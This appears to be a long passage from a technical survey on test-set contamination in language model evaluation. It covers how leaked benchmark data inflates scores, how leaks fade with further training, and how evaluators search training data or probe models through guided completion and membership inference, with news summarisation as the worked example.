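No copy of BLOOMZ trained without FLORES has been published, but Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, pretrained models with and without source-translation pairs from the 2023 test set of another translation benchmark. The models had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and were trained on 325 billion tokens. Including the test pairs raised BLEU by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger, which gained 2.5 times as much on average. Gains on the leaked test were up to 26 points larger than gains on the 2024 edition, so the leak did little to improve the models' translation in general. More copies of each pair generally meant a larger gain, whereas leaking only the source or only the target text had small and inconsistent effects.

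Multiple-choice tests follow a similar pattern. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained several models on the same 7 billion tokens and inserted some test questions into the training data four times each. A model with 124 million parameters scored 5 percentage points higher on these questions than on unseen ones, and a model with 1.6 billion scored 20 points higher. For a 350-million-parameter model, the gap grew from 11 points with four copies of each question to 25 with twelve and 51 with 144.

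There is less evidence for summarisation, and it suggests the opposite effect of model size. Jiang and colleagues repeated their CNN/DailyMail experiment with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and 60 copies of the test pairs. ROUGE-1 rose by only 1.0 point, from 27.5 to 28.4, compared with 4.0 points for the smaller model and a single copy. However, the larger model had six times as much pretraining data, and each of its scores comes from one run. Given the translation results, this is weak evidence that large summarisation models don't gain from having seen the test examples.

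Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of copies for the small model, up to 20. ROUGE scores kept rising with more copies. UniEval scores, which automatically rate a summary's coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, rose at first and then fell. Heavy repetition therefore made the summaries match the references more closely but lowered their quality.

### Whether models forget a leak

Further training on new data can erase the effect of a leak. Bordt and colleagues added test questions to the early training of a 124-million-parameter model, some of them 144 times. After further training on clean text, amounting to about 100 tokens per parameter, the model did no better on the leaked questions than on unseen ones. Some of the effect remained when the model cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead of new text. They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into a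 partly trained OLMo-7B, an open model. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points, but 87 per cent of that gain disappeared after 13 per cent of the remaining training.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, the share of an old update that survives n further steps is

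share remaining = (1 − γλ)ⁿ

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5 per cent of an update is left after 100,000 steps. In practice the learning rate changes during training, so the calculation multiplies together a different factor for each step. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot test questions faster than this. They therefore estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40 per cent of its training data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10 per cent. They did not test these estimates directly.

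The timing of a leak also affects translation scores. In one of Kocyigit and colleagues' runs, an early leak of 100 copies raised the German-to-English score by about 70 BLEU points at first, and the gain was still about 40 points after 100,000 more steps. Copies spread evenly through training had the largest final effect, which is how duplicates of a web page would usually occur.

A model may still store leaked test examples after they stop affecting its score. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters 25 billion tokens of extra pretraining, with five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (short Python programs), inserted near the start. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. The researchers then tuned both groups on the benchmarks' clean training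 splits, and a gap of 2 to 4 points opened between them in almost every case.

After supervised tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns to favour the better ones, they also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on similar tests that had not leaked. Part of the gain may therefore have been real ability. Larger models showed more pure score inflation than smaller ones after supervised tuning, but less after reinforcement learning. The error bars leave out differences between training runs, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

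Supervised tuning can also make a contaminated model worse on the test set. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set. Tuning on MATH's training split made models better at predicting the test solutions if they had seen fewer than ten copies, but worse if they had seen more than ten, apparently by overwriting what they had memorised. A fall in the score after tuning on data without test examples can therefore be a sign of an earlier leak.

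These findings are hard to combine into one rule because the models, tasks and numbers of copies all differ. Among these studies, only Palavalli and colleagues followed a leak with supervised tuning for news and dialogue summarisation, and they found little score inflation left afterwards. None of the studies tested reinforcement learning on summarisation.

A model has less time to forget test examples when they appear in the instruction-tuning data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six reasoning benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3 per cent on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5 per cent after tuning on 15,000 clean examples. Tuning on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2 per cent, so a leak can inflate the score of a model tuned on a modest dataset and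 still leave it below that of a model tuned on far more clean data.

### Longer answers are harder to recall

A model can benefit from a memorised multiple-choice answer just by giving the right option the highest probability, but to reproduce a memorised summary it must get every word right in turn. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.99 to each next word of a memorised reference and samples words according to those probabilities. Its chance of reproducing all 23 words of a typical XSum reference is then 0.99²³, or 79 per cent. The chance falls to 61 per cent for a 50-word CNN/DailyMail reference and 7 per cent for a 260-word Multi-News summary.

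Schaeffer and colleagues measured how this works on MATH. They found that a model's loss on the token in position t of a solution roughly follows

loss at position t = E + A × t^(−α)

where E, A and α depend on the model and the number of copies. A lower loss means a higher probability for the correct token. If E is well above zero, the chance of reproducing a whole solution falls exponentially with its length. With more copies, E drops close to zero and the chance falls more slowly. With enough copies, α rises above 1, and the model becomes more certain so quickly that length hardly matters.

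Randomness in the choice of words reduces recall. For models trained with 1,000 copies of the test set, raising the sampling temperature from 0, where the model always picks the likeliest token, to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of about 40. At temperature 0, scores stayed near the baseline with up to ten copies and jumped to near the maximum at around 100. Rewording the problems or changing the numbers cut scores to nearly zero, regardless of the number of copies. But BLOOMZ still recalled translations from paraphrased sentences, so an evaluator cannot count on rewording to remove the effect.

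None of these studies varied the length of reference summaries. The effect of length is probably weaker for summarisation than for mathematics, because ROUGE gives partial credit. A model that recalls the first half of a Multi-News summary and generates the rest still scores higher, whereas half a solution to a mathematics problem usually gets no credit.

### Assigning exposure at random

When a leak happens by accident, the leaked examples may differ from the others in difficulty or popularity, so comparing scores on the two groups can give a biased estimate. Two papers from 2026 avoid this bias by choosing at random which examples a model sees.

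Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately insert a few test examples a known number of times. Those examples show how the model behaves on text it has memorised, which allows the developer to estimate the probability that any other test example leaked. For each example, the corrected score is

corrected score = P(leaked) × expected clean score + (1 − P(leaked)) × observed score

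Suppose a model scores 0.80 on an XSum article, the probability that the article leaked, P(leaked), is 0.9, and the expected score for a similar clean model is 0.30. The corrected score is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 0.35. The researchers tested the method on pairs of 8-billion-parameter models that differ only in whether their pretraining data included certain test sets. Ten inserted examples were enough to calibrate the simplest estimates of P(leaked), but these estimates were little better than guessing for examples that had leaked only once. Estimating the expected clean score takes much more data. All the tests used multiple-choice or short-answer questions, so the method's accuracy with ROUGE is unknown.

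Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, instead measures the average effect of exposure. Each of 2,048 programming tasks has four possible answers, and only a private record shows which is correct. Singh divided the tasks for each programming language into two random halves and trained two adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to the same model. Adapter A saw the answers to one half and adapter B saw the answers to the other. For every task,

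effect of exposure = score with the adapter that saw the answer − score with the other adapter

Both scores come from the same task, so its difficulty doesn't affect the difference between them, and both adapters had the same amount of training. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and two programming languages. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks. These figures don't predict the effect on summarisation, because a model can write a good summary without having been trained on the reference, whereas here it could only guess, and because each adapter was trained on every record 32 times.

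The design would suit summarisation well. An evaluator with an open model could split XSum's 11,334 test pairs into random halves, tune one adapter on each half, and compare the two adapters' ROUGE scores on every article. Both adapters would learn to write BBC opening sentences from the same number of examples, so the difference would measure the gain from training on that article's own reference.

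## Searching published training data for test examples

To estimate how much a leak raised a score, an evaluator has to know which test examples leaked. If the developer published the training data, the evaluator can search it for those examples. The pretraining corpus and the instruction-tuning mixture need separate searches, because a leak usually raises scores more if it comes late in training.

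### The procedure

1. Obtain the exact files: the version of the benchmark used in the evaluation and, for a tuning mixture, the generated training examples. CNN/DailyMail, for instance, has a version that replaces names with codes, and a search with that version would miss many articles stored with the real names.
2. Strip the templates from the training examples, but record which text was the instruction and which was the answer. Template wording recurs in thousands of examples and would produce matches that have nothing to do with the articles.
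3. Normalise both sides. Put the text in lower case, remove punctuation and reduce repeated spaces to one, so that a curly quotation mark doesn't hide a match.
4. Index the test set's n-grams, the overlapping sequences of n words. A text of L words has L − n + 1 of them, so a 400-word article has 388 sequences of 13 words. If XSum's 11,334 test articles averaged 400 words, the index would have about 4.4 million entries, which fits in an ordinary computer's memory. The program then reads the training data once and looks up every sequence.
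5. Search for articles and reference summaries separately, and note when both match the same training document.
6. Read a sample of the matches to see what they are.
7. Compare the model's scores on matched and unmatched test items.

The fifth step, searching for articles and references separately, matters more in summarisation than in most tasks because the article is much longer than the reference. In a combined search, nearly all the sequences would come from articles, so the result would be little help in judging whether the references leaked. If only the article matches, the model was probably trained on it without the reference. A match on the reference alone may come from a page that repeats a story's first sentence. If both match the same document, the model was probably trained on the pair.

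### A false match and a missed one

Suppose that the Harwick story has one more sentence, which brings the test article to 60 words:

> Council leader Ann Pell said: "We have looked at every option and there is no money left to repair the roof."

The reference is still "Harwick council will close its only swimming pool in March." Three documents in the training data are relevant. The first is a website's copy of the whole story. The second is a profile of Ann Pell that repeats the 16-word quotation but does not report the closure. The third is a tuning example in which a language model has reworded the article and summarised it as "The one public pool in Harwick is to shut this spring."

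| Training document | Longest run shared with the article | Longest run shared with the reference | Does it share 13 words in a row with the article? | Does it reveal the reference's content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website's copy | 60 words | 10 words | Yes | Yes |
| Profile of Ann Pell | 16 words | 2 words ("Harwick council") | Yes | No |
| Reworded pair | Under 8 words | 2 words ("pool in") | No | Yes |

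A rule that flags any shared sequence of 13 words falsely matches the profile and misses the reworded pair. Raising the threshold to 17 words would remove the false match but still miss the reworded pair. Searching the references doesn't distinguish the two documents either, because each shares only two consecutive words with the reference.

The reference has only ten words, so a search for 13-word sequences could not find it even in a perfect copy. The same is true of most Gigaword headlines, which average 8.3 words. For short references, the evaluator can search for the whole normalised text instead, as one search of C4 for XSum's summaries did. Very short headlines will match by coincidence ("Oil prices rise" could be on many pages), so the evaluator should also require a match with the article.

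### Choosing n, the unit and the threshold

Developers have used very different rules to decide whether a test item appears in the training data. The GPT-3 rule flagged an item if it shared a sequence of 8 to 13 words with the training data, with the length depending on the benchmark. The GPT-4 rule searched for three random 50-character strings from each item. In a summarisation item, these strings would nearly always come from the article, so the rule would rarely test for the reference summary.

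Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four rules on 13 benchmarks, none of them for summarisation. They searched the pretraining data of four Llama models and three Pythia models. Each rule gives an item a score between 0 and 1, and the item counts as contaminated if its score exceeds a threshold:

- The n-gram share is the proportion of the item's n-grams that occur in the training data.
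- The token share is the proportion of its tokens that belong to any matching n-gram.
- The extended token share also lets a match continue past a few differing tokens.
- The longest match is the proportion of its tokens in the single longest matching run.

These rules can give different results for the Harwick article. Suppose that, besides the profile, an unrelated training document contains the nine-word sentence "Repairs to the roof would have cost £2 million." In the next table, match lengths are in words instead of tokens, and matches must be exact.

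| Rule | Score with n = 8 | Score with n = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram share | 11/53 = 21% | 4/48 = 8% |
| Word share | 25/60 = 42% | 16/60 = 27% |
| Longest match | 16/60 = 27% | 16/60 = 27% |

With n = 8 and a threshold of 30 per cent, only the word share would flag the article, because it adds up fragments from unrelated documents.

To decide which rule works best, Singh and colleagues asked whether the items it flagged had raised the model's score. Their measure is

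estimated gain = score on all items − score on unmatched items

Under the longest-match rule, 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark showed a statistically significant gain, compared with 33 to 37 under the other rules. On GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, significant gains appeared only under the longest-match rule and only for Llama models. Problems in such benchmarks often contain stock phrases, which the other rules match to unrelated pages.

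Shorter sequences also worked better. When Singh and colleagues applied the n-gram share to PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9 per cent of items had a match at n = 8 but only 33.8 per cent at n = 10. The 65-billion-parameter Llama scored higher on the items matched only at n = 8, so they concluded that the longer sequences had missed contamination. Counting only sequences that occurred several times in the training data also missed items that seemed to matter. Allowing matches to differ by up to five tokens had almost no effect on which items ranked as most contaminated.

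These results do not transfer directly to news. Eight tokens are often about six words, and news articles contain many titles, place names and stock phrases of that length. An evaluator searching for XSum articles could use short sequences to find candidates and then rank them by longest match, which would put a full copy far above an article that shares only a job title.

The best threshold varied from about 0.04 on one benchmark to 0.40 on another, so an evaluator cannot use a standard value. But trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the largest gain tends to exaggerate the gain. A safer method is to choose the threshold on half of the test items and measure the gain on the other half.

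A larger gain does not prove a rule is better, because the rule may flag easier items. One GSM8K problem is about assembling 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, and its longest match in the training data is "cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama models solved it and the two smaller ones did not. Singh and colleagues think this match probably helped, but larger models also solve more problems that were not in their training data.

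### Comparing matched and unmatched items

In an early comparison of this kind, Wei and colleagues, who developed Flan 2021, searched the 2.49 trillion tokens of their model's pretraining data for evaluation items. They followed GPT-3's method, splitting text at spaces and calling an item "dirty" if it shared any sequence of roughly 13 words with the data. They then compared scores on the clean items with scores on all items for 26 datasets.

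The share of clean items ranged from 0.6 per cent on DROP, a reading-comprehension test (61 of 9,536 items), to 99.8 per cent. The researchers inspected the matches and found that 99.6 per cent of those for DROP, and 97.2 per cent of those for the similar SQuADv2, were only in the passages that the questions were about. No DROP items and only five SQuADv2 items had matches in both the question and the answer. The model had therefore seen background text but almost never a question together with its answer.

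Scores did not generally fall on clean items. They were more than 1 per cent lower on four datasets, but two of these had very few clean items (106 for SQuADv2 and 21 for one part of ANLI, an inference test). The other two, PIQA and ReCoRD, ask the model to choose or supply the best continuation of a text. Wei and colleagues thought that having seen the sentence before might have helped, and marked both results with an asterisk. The evidence that it helped is weak. PIQA accuracy was 23.7 per cent on all items and 23.3 per cent on the 896 clean ones, a difference of 0.4 points, while the standard error for 896 items is about 1.4 points.

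The comparison is more informative for datasets with many clean items and many matched ones. HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, had 6,578 clean items out of 10,042, and the model scored 28.7 per cent on the clean items and 28.5 per cent overall. However, Singh and colleagues argue that earlier checks underestimated contamination because they missed some items that mattered and flagged many that did not. Using thresholds chosen for each benchmark, they estimate that contamination raised the largest Llama's scores by 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and by 25 on BIG-Bench Hard. Some of these gains could still reflect differences in difficulty between clean and matched items, since nobody retrained the model without the matched text.

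Wei and colleagues checked the pretraining data but not the tuning mixture, and they did not check any summarisation datasets. Their reassuring finding about passages may not apply to XSum, because a full copy of a BBC story contains both the XSum article and its reference summary, while a web page that contains a DROP passage does not normally contain the questions that researchers later wrote about it.

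Google's check of PaLM 2 included summarisation. Singh and colleagues report in a survey of earlier methods that Google flagged items from XSum, XL-Sum and WikiLingua that shared a sequence of 15 tokens with the training data. This matched 9 to 47 per cent of items, depending on the dataset, with an estimated gain of 0.3 to 0.6 points.

Such a small gain can conceal a larger effect on the matched items. If p is the share of items that match, then

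estimated gain = p × (score on matched items − score on unmatched items)

An overall gain of 0.6 points would mean a difference of 1.3 points between matched and unmatched items if 47 per cent of items matched, but 6.7 points if only 9 per cent did. An evaluator should therefore report both groups' scores as well as the overall gain.

XSum has enough test items to detect a fairly small difference. The search of C4 matched 1,756 of its references and left 9,578 unmatched. The confidence interval that See and colleagues reported for CNN/DailyMail implies that individual articles' ROUGE scores have a standard deviation of about 14 points. If XSum's scores vary as much, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

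14 × √(1/1,756 + 1/9,578) = 0.36

A difference of about 0.7 points would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance. It would raise the overall XSum score by only 0.1.

Even if a model scores clearly higher on matched test items than on unmatched ones, the leak may not be the cause. Stories that many websites copy may be simpler or more formulaic, and so easier to summarise in the BBC's words. Testing a second model whose training data contain no matches can show how much easier they are. Suppose the exposed model scores 38 on matched items and 35 on unmatched ones, while the second model scores 30 and 29. The matched items are then about 1 point easier, and exposure may account for the other 2 points of the exposed model's 3-point difference.

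### Finding reworded copies

Embedding search can find the reworded Harwick pair that n-grams miss. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search then retrieves the training texts whose embeddings are closest to each test item's. "The one public pool in Harwick is to shut this spring" should be close to the reference, but a report that another town is closing its pool may be close too, so a person or a language model has to check the candidates.

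NVIDIA describes such a pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), its report on two open models. The researchers checked their post-training data, for both supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, against 30 benchmarks. They removed recurring templates and reduced each training sample to its problem statement. They then compared each statement with every benchmark question by shared n-grams and by embedding similarity, and shortlisted the most likely matches.

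A language model then classified each pair on the shortlist as contamination (a direct copy, a paraphrase, or a leak of the answer or the method) or as harmless, for example when two texts shared only a style. It also rated how severe any contamination was. The researchers removed a training sample if the model found severe contamination between it and any benchmark question. About 3 per cent of the pairs on the shortlist received that rating. The researchers could use a strong model for this step because the earlier comparisons, which took little compute, had already discarded most pairs.

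The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09 per cent of the post-training data. These matched 1,808 benchmark questions (6.0 per cent of the total) across 22 of the 30 benchmarks. A very small share of the training data can therefore affect a much larger share of the test questions. The pipeline removed about 11 samples for each matched question, so deleting only one per question would have left most of the leaked material in place.

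To test the pipeline, NVIDIA's researchers made more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks at a computer's command line) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The alterations ranged from misspellings to paraphrases and translations. The researchers mixed the altered questions with a similar number of harmless samples on the same subjects. The judge identified 87.5 per cent of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1 per cent of the GPQA ones, and wrongly flagged only one harmless sample. If it detected real leaks at the same rates, the data still contained roughly 3,000 to 5,500 severely contaminated samples after the removal, but real leaks may be easier or harder to recognise than artificial ones.

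A summarisation version should keep both the article and the answer from each training sample and have the judge check each. Reducing the sample to its problem statement keeps the article but may discard the answer, which is where the reference summary normally is. The judge also needs a stricter standard for summaries than for exam questions, because two summaries written independently from the same story will resemble each other. In the Harwick case, it would have to decide whether the reworded summary came from the reference or was written from the article alone. If the text is not enough to tell, a record of how the developer produced the sample is better evidence than the judge's verdict.

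Smaller projects can use a two-stage audit, in which a search that needs little compute finds candidates for later review. Chanda and colleagues carried out the first stage on their pool of 309 tuning tasks. They compared about 6 million examples with 21,606 items from six benchmarks and found no exact copies after normalisation. A search for shared 13-grams produced 424 candidates, 275 of them from a set of hard MATH problems. It flagged 20.8 per cent of that set and less than 1 per cent of each of the other five benchmarks.

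The audit does not treat these candidates as confirmed leaks, since repeated templates, mathematical expressions and standard instructions can also produce a shared 13-gram. Without the second stage, the true rate for the MATH problems could be from zero to 20.8 per cent, or higher if the search missed reworded copies. The audit included a semantic check for such copies, but the published table covers only exact copies and shared 13-grams.

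An audit also covers only the benchmarks someone searched for. Newsroom is one of the most heavily weighted tasks in Chanda and colleagues' mixture, but none of their six benchmarks is for summarisation. Anyone testing the group's models on Newsroom would have to run a new search.

### Problems peculiar to summarisation data

The evaluator should also search a benchmark's own training split for its test items. Publishers update stories and sometimes post them again at a new address, so a dataset may contain two versions of the same story. XSum's random split puts 90 per cent of its articles in the training set, so if a test article has one near-duplicate elsewhere in the dataset, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the near-duplicate is in the training set. If 2 per cent of XSum's stories had a near-duplicate, about 1.8 per cent of test items would have one in the training set.

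CNN/DailyMail is split by date, which gives more protection against duplicates, because a copy of a test article in the training split would have to be at least a month older than the test article.

An exact search will not find every training article that reveals a test reference. Evaluators can supplement it with Rush and colleagues' control for Gigaword, which reused the headline of the most similar training article as the summary of each test article. Most of those headlines probably came from similar stories rather than duplicates, but evaluators could check any items that score very high for duplicates.

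The same story can also appear in several datasets with different reference summaries. Newsroom covers the whole period of both CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and a Multi-News group may include an article from CNN or the BBC. A model tuned on one dataset's training split may therefore have seen another dataset's test article, paired with a page description or an editor's summary instead of the test reference. Neither dataset's developers would notice this by checking only their own splits. The evaluator should search every summarisation dataset in the mixture for every test article and record the summary paired with each match.

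A model may not have trained on the full text of long articles in the data files. Flan 2021's tuning cut inputs off after 1,024 tokens, so if the only match is near the end of a long article, the model may never have seen it. Searching the examples after truncation avoids counting such matches. Wei and colleagues also packed several short examples into each training sequence. A program that searches a packed sequence as one continuous text can find n-grams that run from the end of one summary into the start of the next article and appear in neither.

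Inverted templates put the reference summary in the input and the article in the answer, so a search of only one field would miss either the summary or the article. Flan 2021 limits answers to 256 tokens, so the model practised writing only the opening of a long article.

XSum needs one more check because a match on a reference could come from a full web copy of the story or from a page that quotes only its first sentence. To tell which, the evaluator can put the reference back at the start of the article, where it originally appeared, and search for a sequence that runs from the reference into the next sentence. For the Harwick story, one such sequence is "only swimming pool in March councillors voted 14 to 9 on Tuesday to". A page that quotes only the opening sentence would not contain these 13 words, but a full copy would, unless the website had put a caption or an advertisement between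 the first two sentences.

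## Testing a model whose training data are not published

Most leading models come without a published list of training data, so an evaluator has to look for traces of a benchmark in the model's behaviour. Some tests need only the text that the model writes, while others need the probability it assigns to each word of a text that the evaluator supplies. Anyone can obtain these probabilities from a model with downloadable weights. However, Yi and Li (2026) point out in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* that most existing tests depend on such internal information, which closed models don't provide.

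### Guided completion

In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) proposed a test that needs only text output from the model. The tester names a dataset and a split in the prompt, gives the first part of an example and instructs the model to finish it exactly as it appears in the dataset. If the model returns the rest word for word, it was probably trained on that text.

The test was run on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using ten random examples from each split. Two splits from each of seven datasets gave 14 verdicts per model. GPT-4 also served as the judge, comparing each completion with the original after seeing a few human-labelled cases. A split counted as contaminated if at least one completion was an exact match or at least two were near-exact. Two human experts applied the same rule to the same completions. GPT-4's verdicts matched theirs on all 14 splits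 when GPT-4 was the model under test and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5, which the paper reports as 92 to 100 per cent.

That figure measures how well GPT-4 recognises a copied passage. It does not measure how often the test detects training, because the experts also judged from the completions and did not know what the models had trained on. The result for GPT-3.5 is even weaker, because the automatic rule scored 13 out of 14 by answering "no" for every split. It missed only XSum's test split.

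For GPT-4, the rule and the experts both flagged XSum's test split but not its training split. They flagged neither split of SAMSum. This is a historical result about a 2023 model, and it does not show that OpenAI trained on the XSum files, since an ordinary web copy of a BBC story could also lead to an exact match.

Golchin and Surdeanu also tried a rule that needs no judge. They gave the model a general prompt that did not name the dataset, and checked whether the guided prompt's completions were significantly closer to the originals. On XSum, the guided prompt raised GPT-4's average ROUGE-L from 0.18 to 0.38 for training examples and from 0.23 to 0.38 for test examples, so the rule flagged both splits. They argue that only contamination can explain such a rise, because the prompts differ only in whether they name the dataset and split. But in their published example, only the guided prompt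 includes an instruction to match the original exactly, which could account for some of the difference.

The best evidence that the test works comes from models known to have been trained on the data in question. After Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on part of the XSum training split, the model reproduced at least one of those examples exactly. GPT-4 produced near copies of questions from GSM8K's training set, which OpenAI had acknowledged using in training.

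A negative result is much less informative, partly because ten examples are so few. If a model can reproduce a share p of a split, the chance of finding at least one exact match among n examples is

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing ten examples gives a 40 per cent chance of catching at least one memorised example if the model has memorised one in 20, and a 10 per cent chance if it has memorised one in 100. In the second case, an evaluator would need to test 299 examples for a 95 per cent chance. Filters against reproducing copyrighted text can also hide what a model has memorised. Golchin and Surdeanu suspected such filters when an older test, which involves prompting the model for the first examples of each split, gave no clear result for GPT-4 on any of the 14 splits.

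Completion tests can also produce false alarms. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), which examines both kinds of error in these tests, cites earlier work on models that complete text word for word without having explicitly trained on it. Short endings are the easiest to guess. A model given all but the last word of "Harwick council will close its only swimming pool in March" has a fair chance of naming the right month, especially if the prompt includes the article. Evaluators should therefore leave most of the reference summary for the model to complete. They should also test articles and references separately, as they would when searching training data.

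### Membership inference on summarisation models

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Tang, Lueck and colleagues tried it on summarisation models in *Assessing Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2023), because a model trained on medical records might reveal whose records were used. They fine-tuned two small models, BART-base and Flan-T5 base, on SAMSum, CNN/DailyMail and MIMIC, a collection of radiology reports.

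Their main signal is similarity to the reference. Training pushes a model's summaries towards the references it trains on, so its summary of a training document should be closer to the reference than its summary of an unseen one. The evaluator has to learn how close is suspicious, and does so with a shadow model, a second summariser trained for this purpose:

1. Take pairs from the same dataset that the target model has not trained on. For SAMSum, Tang and colleagues set aside 2,000.
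2. Train the shadow model on half of them.
3. Have it summarise the documents from both halves, and measure each summary's similarity to its reference with ROUGE and a neural similarity score.
4. Train a classifier to tell from these scores which pairs the shadow model trained on.
5. Apply the classifier to the target model's summaries.

The researchers tested the classifier on equal numbers of training pairs and unseen pairs, so random guessing would be right half the time. They also reported the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier rates a random training pair as more likely to be training data than a random unseen pair. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for a small neural-network classifier.

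| Dataset | BART: accuracy | BART: AUC | Flan-T5: accuracy | Flan-T5: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 61.7% | 0.66 | 63.1% | 0.67 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 52.3% | 0.56 | 53.1% | 0.56 |
| MIMIC | 67.1% | 0.71 | 67.9% | 0.72 |

The test is therefore only slightly better than chance on CNN/DailyMail. The researchers also swapped sentences in each document and found that summaries of training documents changed less than summaries of unseen ones. Adding this signal to the test raised BART's accuracy by about a percentage point on each dataset. The signal can also be used without the reference summary, but BART's accuracy then falls to 57 per cent on SAMSum and 51 per cent on CNN/DailyMail.

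With a stricter threshold, the classifier flags fewer pairs, but those it flags are more likely to be training data. When Tang and colleagues limited false positives to 0.1 per cent of unseen pairs, the classifier found 3 per cent of BART's MIMIC training pairs, or 305 correct detections for 10 false ones. On SAMSum it found 2 per cent.

Flan-T5 had already trained on SAMSum before the experiment began, which complicates its results. The paper does not discuss this. Tang and colleagues pooled all of SAMSum's splits before dividing the pairs again, so if they divided them at random, about 90 per cent of the "unseen" pairs came from the official training split. In that case, the classifier was detecting the latest round of fine-tuning, and earlier exposure through Flan did not count as membership.

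Earlier exposure to the data through a large mixture would probably be harder to detect. The AUC rose as the target model made more passes over its training data and fell as the training set grew, and a mixture such as Flan 2021 uses only a small share of the examples in a large dataset. The need for a shadow model is also a practical obstacle, although the classifier still worked when the shadow and target models had different architectures.

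### Tests that use token probabilities

With access to token probabilities, the evaluator can measure directly how familiar a text is to the model. The simplest score is the loss, the average negative log probability of the text's tokens. Memorised text has a low loss, but so does text that is merely predictable, such as a stock phrase. Two common scores try to correct for this:

zlib score = loss ÷ size of the text after compression

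Min-K% score = average log probability of the K per cent of tokens that the model finds least likely

Repetitive text compresses well, so the zlib score makes a low loss on it less suspicious. Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens. In the ten-word Harwick reference, a K of 20 would keep two words (treating each word as one token). The score is −3.5 if a model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, and −0.4 if it has memorised the sentence and gives them 0.6 and 0.7. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, Min-K% detects word-for-word overlap well but does worse on paraphrases.

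*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang et al., 2026) compared 18 membership tests on OLMo 2, whose training data are public. It matched training texts with unseen ones in vocabulary and length, and where possible in date and quality, so that a test could not succeed by detecting a difference other than membership. A classifier given only the texts, without access to the model, did no better than chance. The zlib score, one of the oldest and simplest tests, tied for the best average AUC at 0.68. Min-K% reached 0.66 and the plain loss 0.65. Guided completion scored 0.49, no better than guessing on typical training texts.

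Even these modest averages overstate how well the tests work on other kinds of text, because worked mathematics problems such as GSM8K's were the easiest to detect. Without them, the average AUC of the more effective tests was between 0.55 and 0.61, depending on the training stage. Shi and colleagues included no summarisation data. They left out the Flan data in OLMo 2's training, the most likely place to find XSum or CNN/DailyMail, because they could not match the lengths of its texts.

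They then repeated the comparison with unmatched texts. AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, some rising and others falling. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the AUC of the plain loss rose by 0.29 while that of the zlib score fell by 0.31. This is a serious problem for CNN/DailyMail because the dataset is split by date. A test that compares its training and test articles may detect a change in the news rather than whether the model was trained on the articles.

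Fine-tuned models may be easier to test. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) checks whether a model gives the correct token an unusually high probability at positions where its top guess is wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, this test found 14.0 per cent of training examples, compared with 1.8 per cent for earlier work.

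### Dataset inference

Membership scores too weak to classify a single example can give a clear result when combined across many examples. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) uses this idea to test whether a model was trained on a whole dataset. The evaluator needs a suspect set and a comparison set that the model has certainly not seen. The procedure calculates several membership scores for every text, uses half of the texts to learn how to weight those scores, and then compares the two sets' average weighted scores on the other half. The test is positive if the suspect set's average indicates membership more strongly than the comparison set's and the p-value is below 0.1.

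Suppose a weighted score has an AUC of only 0.55. If the scores are bell-shaped and equally spread in both sets, the suspect texts average d = 0.18 standard deviations higher. With n texts in each set, the test statistic is about

t = d × √(n ÷ 2)

The t-statistic needs to exceed roughly 1.3 for a p-value below 0.1. With 100 texts per set, t would be about 1.3, so the test would miss the exposure about half the time. With 1,000 texts per set, t would be 4.0, which is very strong evidence.

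But the formula magnifies any difference between the sets, whatever its cause. If the comparison texts are 0.18 standard deviations harder for the model because they are newer or use rarer names, t is also 4.0, and adding texts makes the false alarm look more convincing. The comparison set therefore has to come from the same distribution as the suspect set.

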